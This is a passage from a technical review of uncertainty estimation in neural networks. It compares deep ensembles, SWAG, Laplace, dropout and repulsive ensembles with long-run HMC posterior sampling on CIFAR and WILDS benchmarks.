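| Comparison | Same number of members | Similar training cost | Same trained networks | Similar accuracy |
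|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and last-layer Laplace ensembles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ensembles of SWAG averages and SWAG ensembles | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Deep ensemble and SWAG ensemble, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep ensemble and one SWAG network, corrupted CIFAR-10 | No | No | No | No |
| Deep ensemble and mean-field posterior, full titanium dioxide data | No | Yes | No | No |

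Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal compute, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from having several times the training. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* allows a rough comparison of this kind. On CIFAR-100, a network trained for up to 100 passes through the data and SWAG added another 100, so one SWAG network took about as much training as two plain ones. The two plain networks had a better NLL (0.885 against 0.960) and nearly the same ECE. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, SWAG added only 25 passes to the original 200, and one SWAG network beat two plain ones on NLL (0.146 against 0.161) with little more than half the training. These training figures exclude SWAG's search over 21 learning rates.

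Plain ensembles have an even greater advantage in memory use. For each CIFAR-100 network, SWAG stored 100 earlier deviations of the weights. A single SWAG network therefore used more memory than a plain ensemble of twenty networks, which had a far better NLL.

Calibration scores can be misleading when methods differ in accuracy. In another WILDS task, the network has to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received. Last-layer IVON got only 0.3% of the shifted images right, with an ECE of 0.009, while the deep ensemble got 12.2% right, with an ECE of 0.071. IVON's predictions were well calibrated only because it had learned almost nothing and gave every answer very low confidence.

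Temperature scaling could also change the rankings. Large plain and Laplace ensembles on CIFAR-100 are probably both underconfident, and scaling each one might remove most of the plain ensemble's advantage in ECE. The researchers compared the ensembles without temperature scaling, so their result applies to the methods as people would ordinarily use them.

The choice of tuning data also matters here, as it did for the radial ensemble on the retinal images. Seligmann and colleagues tuned on shifted validation data where WILDS provided them, but never on the test data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tuned only on familiar data, so its small OOD gains did not come from choosing settings that worked well on unfamiliar inputs.

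## Comparison with long-run posterior sampling and the role of separate modes

Benchmarks score predictions against the true labels, so they can't show whether a good score comes from a close approximation to the posterior. Some studies test this by comparing methods that need less computation with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the best available reference. In the largest of these comparisons, a deep ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than a full-support Gaussian's were, but HMC itself did badly on corrupted images.

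### How HMC works and what it produces

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape, where low ground means high posterior density. To produce a sample, it gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and then either accepts the end point or returns to the start. The accept-or-reject rule corrects for the finite step size, so a chain run for long enough draws from the exact posterior. Each small step uses the gradient over all the training data, whereas stochastic-gradient MCMC uses a mini-batch. HMC still produces a finite list of weight settings, so the reference has discrete support too.

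*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports HMC runs on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. The main network was a 20-layer residual network, small even for 2021, with 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. The training images were not randomly altered, because such alterations have no clear interpretation as a likelihood. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour. The researchers ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, giving 720 networks. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 passes for their deep ensemble of 50 networks.

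Nobody can prove that such a run has found all the important regions of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains agreed, using a standard ratio that is close to 1 when they do. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some individual weights, so the chains had reached different places in weight space while making mostly similar predictions.

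### How closely cheaper methods match HMC

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with those of HMC using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. This total variation over class labels can take any value from 0 to 1, even for a discrete approximation, whose total variation from the posterior over weights is always 1.

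The table also shows results on corrupted versions of the images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Support | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | Discrete | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Single network | One atom | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
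| Deep ensemble of 50 | Discrete | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, 50 samples | Full | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, basic | Discrete | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, momentum and cyclical steps | Discrete | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |

The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than the Gaussian was by every measure, on both clean and corrupted images. If the ensemble's zero probability over most of weight space were the main source of error in predictions, the ensemble should have been further from HMC than the Gaussian. According to the paper's text, the ensemble was also closer to HMC than basic stochastic-gradient MCMC in total variation on clean images, but in the paper's table it is slightly further away.

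Agreement partly reflects accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right on 90% of the images must agree on at least 80% of them. Total variation is more informative, but the HMC reference has some error too. If the samples were all independent draws from one distribution, one chain would differ from the other two by at most about 0.06, not the 0.074 in the HMC row. So the samples within a chain must be correlated, or the chains must have covered slightly different functions.

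The comparison also shows that a method can understate the posterior's uncertainty and still match its confidence to its accuracy. The deep ensemble and the mean-field Gaussian were more confident than HMC, so they were overconfident relative to the posterior. But they were better calibrated against the true labels than HMC, which was clearly underconfident on CIFAR-10.

Individual HMC networks were often extremely confident. For some test images, some sampled networks assigned the correct class a probability close to 1, while others assigned it a probability close to 0. Averaging these predictions produced moderate probabilities. A set of atoms can therefore represent a lot of uncertainty even if hardly any of its members are uncertain individually.

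HMC was only slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 for photographs of house numbers, while the deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised method that measures the distance between features scored 0.882 and 0.991, respectively.

### Why HMC did badly on corrupted images

HMC was about as accurate as a single ordinary network on the corrupted images, and six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble. At high levels of corruption, the single network did better than all 720 HMC networks together.

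Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the individual samples. Ordinary training searches for weights with very low loss, but most of the posterior's probability lies where the loss is somewhat higher, because that region has far more volume. Averaging more than compensates for this on clean images, but on corrupted images the individual networks get so much worse that averaging can't compensate.

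They tested the explanation with a small network trained on handwritten digits. With strong random noise added to the test images, an ordinary network was right almost 60% of the time and a single HMC network about 20%. They then raised the posterior density to the power of 1,000, which concentrates the probability on the best-fitting weights. HMC samples from this narrower distribution were about as robust as the ordinary network, so in this test a wider distribution over the weights made the network less robust.

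A closer approximation to the posterior is not always less robust. Basic stochastic-gradient MCMC was slightly closer to HMC than the ensemble, and slightly more accurate on corrupted images. But given the results, good performance on shifted data is not evidence of a good posterior approximation, and could even be a sign of a poor one.

### Ensembles with dropout

Dropout can bring an ensemble closer to the HMC reference. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, trained 50 networks with dropout and made one random pass through each. They used the same architecture and the published HMC samples:

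| Predictions | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.7% | 0.059 | – | – | 71.1% |
| Plain ensemble | 88.8% | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.298 | 78.5% |
| Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.222 | 76.3% |

The dropout ensemble was closer to HMC than the plain ensemble was in accuracy, calibration error and predicted probabilities. It also had some of HMC's faults. Its calibration error on clean images was twice the plain ensemble's, and it was less accurate on corrupted images.

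Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rates to bring the results close to HMC's, so part of the match is by design. This is a reasonable way to find out what dropout can reproduce, but it requires an HMC run. More passes per network changed the results very little, so the gain came mainly from training with dropout, not from the many more atoms that dropout makes available.

Balabanov and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect dropout to help. In the variational objective, an ensemble of $K$ well-separated members lowers the KL divergence by $\log K$, or 3.9 nats for 50 members. Dropout lowers it by an amount that grows with the number of units and equals 32.5 nats for 100 units at a dropout rate of 0.1. But they caution that a lower divergence need not mean better predictions. In their toy problems, with two hidden layers of ten units, ordinary dropout ensembles matched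 HMC less well than plain ensembles did.

### One mode or several

Wilson and Izmailov attribute the success of deep ensembles to the range of functions they cover. In their view, networks within one mode predict nearly the same thing, whereas networks from different modes disagree. A few networks from several modes can then approximate the predictive average better than any number from one mode.

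A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a predicted probability has variance $V_b$ between the averages of different modes and variance $V_w$ within each mode. Draw $J$ modes in proportion to their posterior probability, and then $S$ networks from each. The squared error of the average prediction is, on average,

$$\frac{V_b}{J} + \frac{V_w}{JS}$$

More samples per mode reduce only the second term. With $V_b = 0.04$ and $V_w = 0.01$, the typical errors are:

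| Modes | Networks per mode | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.091 |

Five networks, each from a different mode, give half the error of covering one mode perfectly. Adding 95 more samples from the same five modes reduces the error about as much as training a sixth network. Extra samples would help much more if most of the variance were within modes, so the argument depends on the actual sizes of the variances within and between modes.

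Wilson and Izmailov tested their account on a one-dimensional regression problem, with 200 HMC chains as the reference. The ensemble's predictions quickly got closer to HMC's as they added networks, up to 50. With variational inference, drawing more samples hardly changed the distance to HMC, and the predictions remained far too confident between clusters of data. More samples remove only the random error, so the remaining error must come from the Gaussian approximation.

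### Disagreement within and between training runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much networks disagree within one training run and between separate runs. They drew networks from around a single trained solution in several ways and compared them with networks trained from different random starts. The measure of disagreement in this table is proportional to the mutual information that serves as the epistemic part of uncertainty. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers:

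| How the five networks were obtained | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian over five main directions | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

The independent Gaussian has full support, but its samples disagreed less than a tenth as much as five separately trained networks. Its widths came from the last part of training, so samples from a wider Gaussian would disagree more, but Fort and colleagues found that this extra disagreement lowers accuracy. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks were more diverse than samples from around one solution, and the gap was larger for harder tasks and stronger networks.

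Even networks from separate runs are less diverse than they would be if their errors were unrelated. In that case, two networks that are each right on 90% of images with ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of the images. Trained networks disagree less because they tend to misclassify the same images. Most of the diversity came from the random starting weights, and some came from the random order of the training data.

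Earlier work had found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, so the modes are not completely isolated. Fort and colleagues confirmed that accuracy stays nearly constant along such a path while the predictions change considerably. They therefore use "mode" to mean a distinct function, not a separate region of weight space.

The HMC results support this. With the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one, although a single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with very diverse functions. One long chain of stochastic-gradient MCMC also came about as close to HMC as 50 separate training runs did. Covering several functions matters in both accounts, but a sampler that can travel far enough may not need separate starting points to do so.

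### What larger ensembles converge to

Adding members to a deep ensemble reduces its random error, but the ensemble does not in general approach the posterior. Suppose the posterior over a single weight has two equally probable modes, and training sends every starting value below 1 to the left mode and all others to the right. If the starting values are drawn from a standard Gaussian, about 84% of the members end up at the left mode. Increasing the ensemble to a thousand members keeps this share close to 84%, although the left mode has a posterior probability of 50%.

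Wild and colleagues describe the cause in terms of an objective over distributions:

$$L(Q) = \int \ell(w)\,dQ(w) + \lambda\,D(Q, P)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $Q$ is the distribution over weights, and $D$ penalises distance from a reference distribution $P$. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is the KL divergence, $P$ is the prior and $\lambda = 1$, the posterior is the only minimum. Without the second term, all mixtures of the best weight settings are equally good. If two settings have the same lowest loss, $L$ is the same whether $Q$ splits its probability 50:50 between them, splits it 99:1, or puts it all on one. The starting weights then determine which split the ensemble gets. Weight decay doesn't help, because it only changes $\ell$.

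Balabanov and colleagues measured the remaining error on toy problems by comparing plain ensembles of 1,024 networks with 8,000 HMC samples. On the problem with the most clearly separated classes, the total variation was 0.028 in the region of the training data and 0.075 in a much larger region around it. With two classes and 1,024 networks, random error in the ensemble's average is at most 0.016. Most of the error outside the data therefore seems systematic, and adding more networks would not remove it. This fits Sommer and Rügamer's position that ensembles validly approximate the posterior only in special cases.

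### Members that repel each other

One can give ensembles a guarantee by making the members interact during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, use the update

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right)$$

where $k$ is a kernel, a function that is large when two members are close together. The first term in the brackets moves a member towards higher posterior density. The fraction estimates how the density of members changes around $w_i$, and subtracting it pushes the member away from crowded areas. The two effects balance when the members are distributed like the posterior. Langevin noise has a similar role, since it also stops the members from collapsing onto the peaks.

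The guarantee applies only to infinitely many members with an exact density estimate. For example, suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian over one weight and the kernel is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two members settle at about −0.49 and 0.49. Infinitely many members reach a standard deviation of 0.87, still below the posterior's 1, because the kernel blurs the density estimate. A narrower kernel reduces this bias but needs more members. With millions of weights and a few dozen members, the density estimate will be very crude.

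Repulsion between weights can also push apart the weights of networks that still compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried repelling the members' predictions on batches of training data. On a one-dimensional regression problem, this version closely resembled HMC, while plain ensembles and ensembles with weight-space repulsion failed to show the uncertainty between two clusters of data. Wilson and Izmailov had found that a plain ensemble captured this kind of uncertainty well, so the result evidently depends on the problem and the network.

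On images, the results were mixed. The table shows versions with the same density estimate. The OOD inputs were handwritten digits for the clothing dataset FashionMNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10:

| Ensemble | OOD AUROC, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | OOD AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.958 | 85.6% | 0.049 | 0.843 |
| Repulsion between weights | 0.960 | 85.9% | 0.053 | 0.838 |
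| Repulsion between predictions | 0.971 | 84.9% | 0.044 | 0.791 |

These AUROCs use the entropy of the average prediction. When D'Angelo and Fortuin used disagreement between members instead, repulsion between predictions raised the CIFAR-10 score from 0.736 to 0.758, which is still lower than the plain ensemble's score with entropy. A better convergence guarantee did not reliably improve detection at practical ensemble sizes.

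Wild and colleagues also propose ensembles whose members repel each other, but they derive the repulsion from the penalty $D$ in their objective. With a suitable penalty, the objective has a single minimum, and they prove that the ensemble reaches it in the limit of infinitely many members and infinite training time. If the penalty is not the KL divergence, that minimum may not be the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

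### Randomness in only some of the weights

If the aim is to cover functions, not every weight may need to be random. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) argues that full randomness is unnecessary and that networks with only some random weights are just as principled.

It is easy to see how a single random number could be enough when the output is a number. Let $F_x$ be the cumulative distribution function of the desired prediction for input $x$, and let $u$ be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then

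$$y = F_x^{-1}(u)$$

has exactly the desired distribution. A sufficiently large network with fixed weights can approximate this function of $x$ and $u$ as closely as needed, provided that the function is reasonably well behaved. One random bias can supply $u$. The distribution over weights then lies on a single line, but its predictions can have almost any shape at each input.

This concerns what such a network can express, but training may not find the right function. Even if the network gets the distribution right at each input, its joint predictions for several inputs may be wrong.

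The paper also compared fully and partly random networks under four kinds of approximate inference. Making all the weights random did not consistently improve predictions, and at least one partly random network usually did better. This does not show that a partly random network chosen in advance would do better, since the best of several options can win partly by luck.

### Larger networks and newer samplers

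More recent work suggests that larger networks have less fragmented posteriors. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study networks with more hidden units than they need. Such networks can divide one ReLU unit's contribution among several copies without changing the network's output. Under their theory, with nine inputs and two copies, each copy's share has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15%. The possible splits form a continuous set of weight settings with equal posterior density, and one atom in that set is enough to represent its predictions.

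They also find that, as networks grow, the posterior of each weight becomes more like its prior. Their simplest example is a linear network that computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m\, x$$

with a Gaussian prior on every weight. Suppose $M = 100$, the prior variance is 1, and the data fix the total slope at exactly 1. Each weight still has a mean of 0 and a variance close to 1, and the correlation between $a_m$ and $b_m$ is only about 0.01. An approximation with the same means and variances but no correlations would give the slope a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The tiny correlations contain everything the network has learned.

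Judging a posterior one weight at a time can be misleading. A mean-field Gaussian can match the posterior's width for every weight and still not preserve the function the network learned. To preserve it, the Gaussian may have to be much narrower than the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights in their HMC samples varied about as much as under the prior, although the predictions were accurate.

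Microcanonical Langevin sampling can explore neural network posteriors much faster than HMC. It moves through weight space at a constant speed, and the gradient and random noise change only its direction. The original version needs the full training data at every step. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to mini-batches, using the random error in the mini-batch gradients in place of added noise.

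They prove that this leaves the target distribution unchanged in the idealised continuous-time limit if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, which real mini-batch noise is not. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian test problem with correlated noise, the simple version had a squared bias of 0.50, or an error of about 100% in a weight's estimated variance. Rescaling each gradient by a running estimate of its noise reduced the squared bias to 0.055, or an error of about 33%. Basic stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics had a squared bias of 0.19. So even the improved sampler can be noticeably biased, and running it for longer would not remove the bias.

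Sommer and colleagues start several sampling chains from separately trained networks, using ten chains in their regression tests. This combines ensembling with posterior sampling, since the separately trained networks cover different functions and each chain then explores the area around its starting point. They report state-of-the-art results.

### What extra samples per mode add

Wilson and Izmailov compared deep ensembles with MultiSWAG on blurred CIFAR-10 images, drawing 20 samples from each of MultiSWAG's Gaussians. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a clearly better negative log-likelihood (NLL), even with many separately trained networks. On lightly blurred images, it helped mainly when there were few separately trained networks. The two methods took the same time to train, but MultiSWAG needed 20 times as many networks for each prediction.

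Using only the centre of each Gaussian gave much of this gain without the extra networks. It also beat deep ensembles with the same amount of computation for training and prediction, so the improvement came partly from better locations for the atoms.

Fort and colleagues likewise found that drawing ten samples around each solution and training more networks gave complementary benefits on CIFAR-10. Local sampling helped less when the individual networks were better trained.

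In the comparison with HMC, the basic stochastic-gradient chain took 10,000 passes through the data, less than half as many as the ensemble of 50, and came slightly closer to HMC. But it averaged 900 networks, 18 times as many as the ensemble, and each one has to be stored and run for every prediction. The cyclical version came closer still with 180 networks, so spacing out the samples was more useful than storing more of them.
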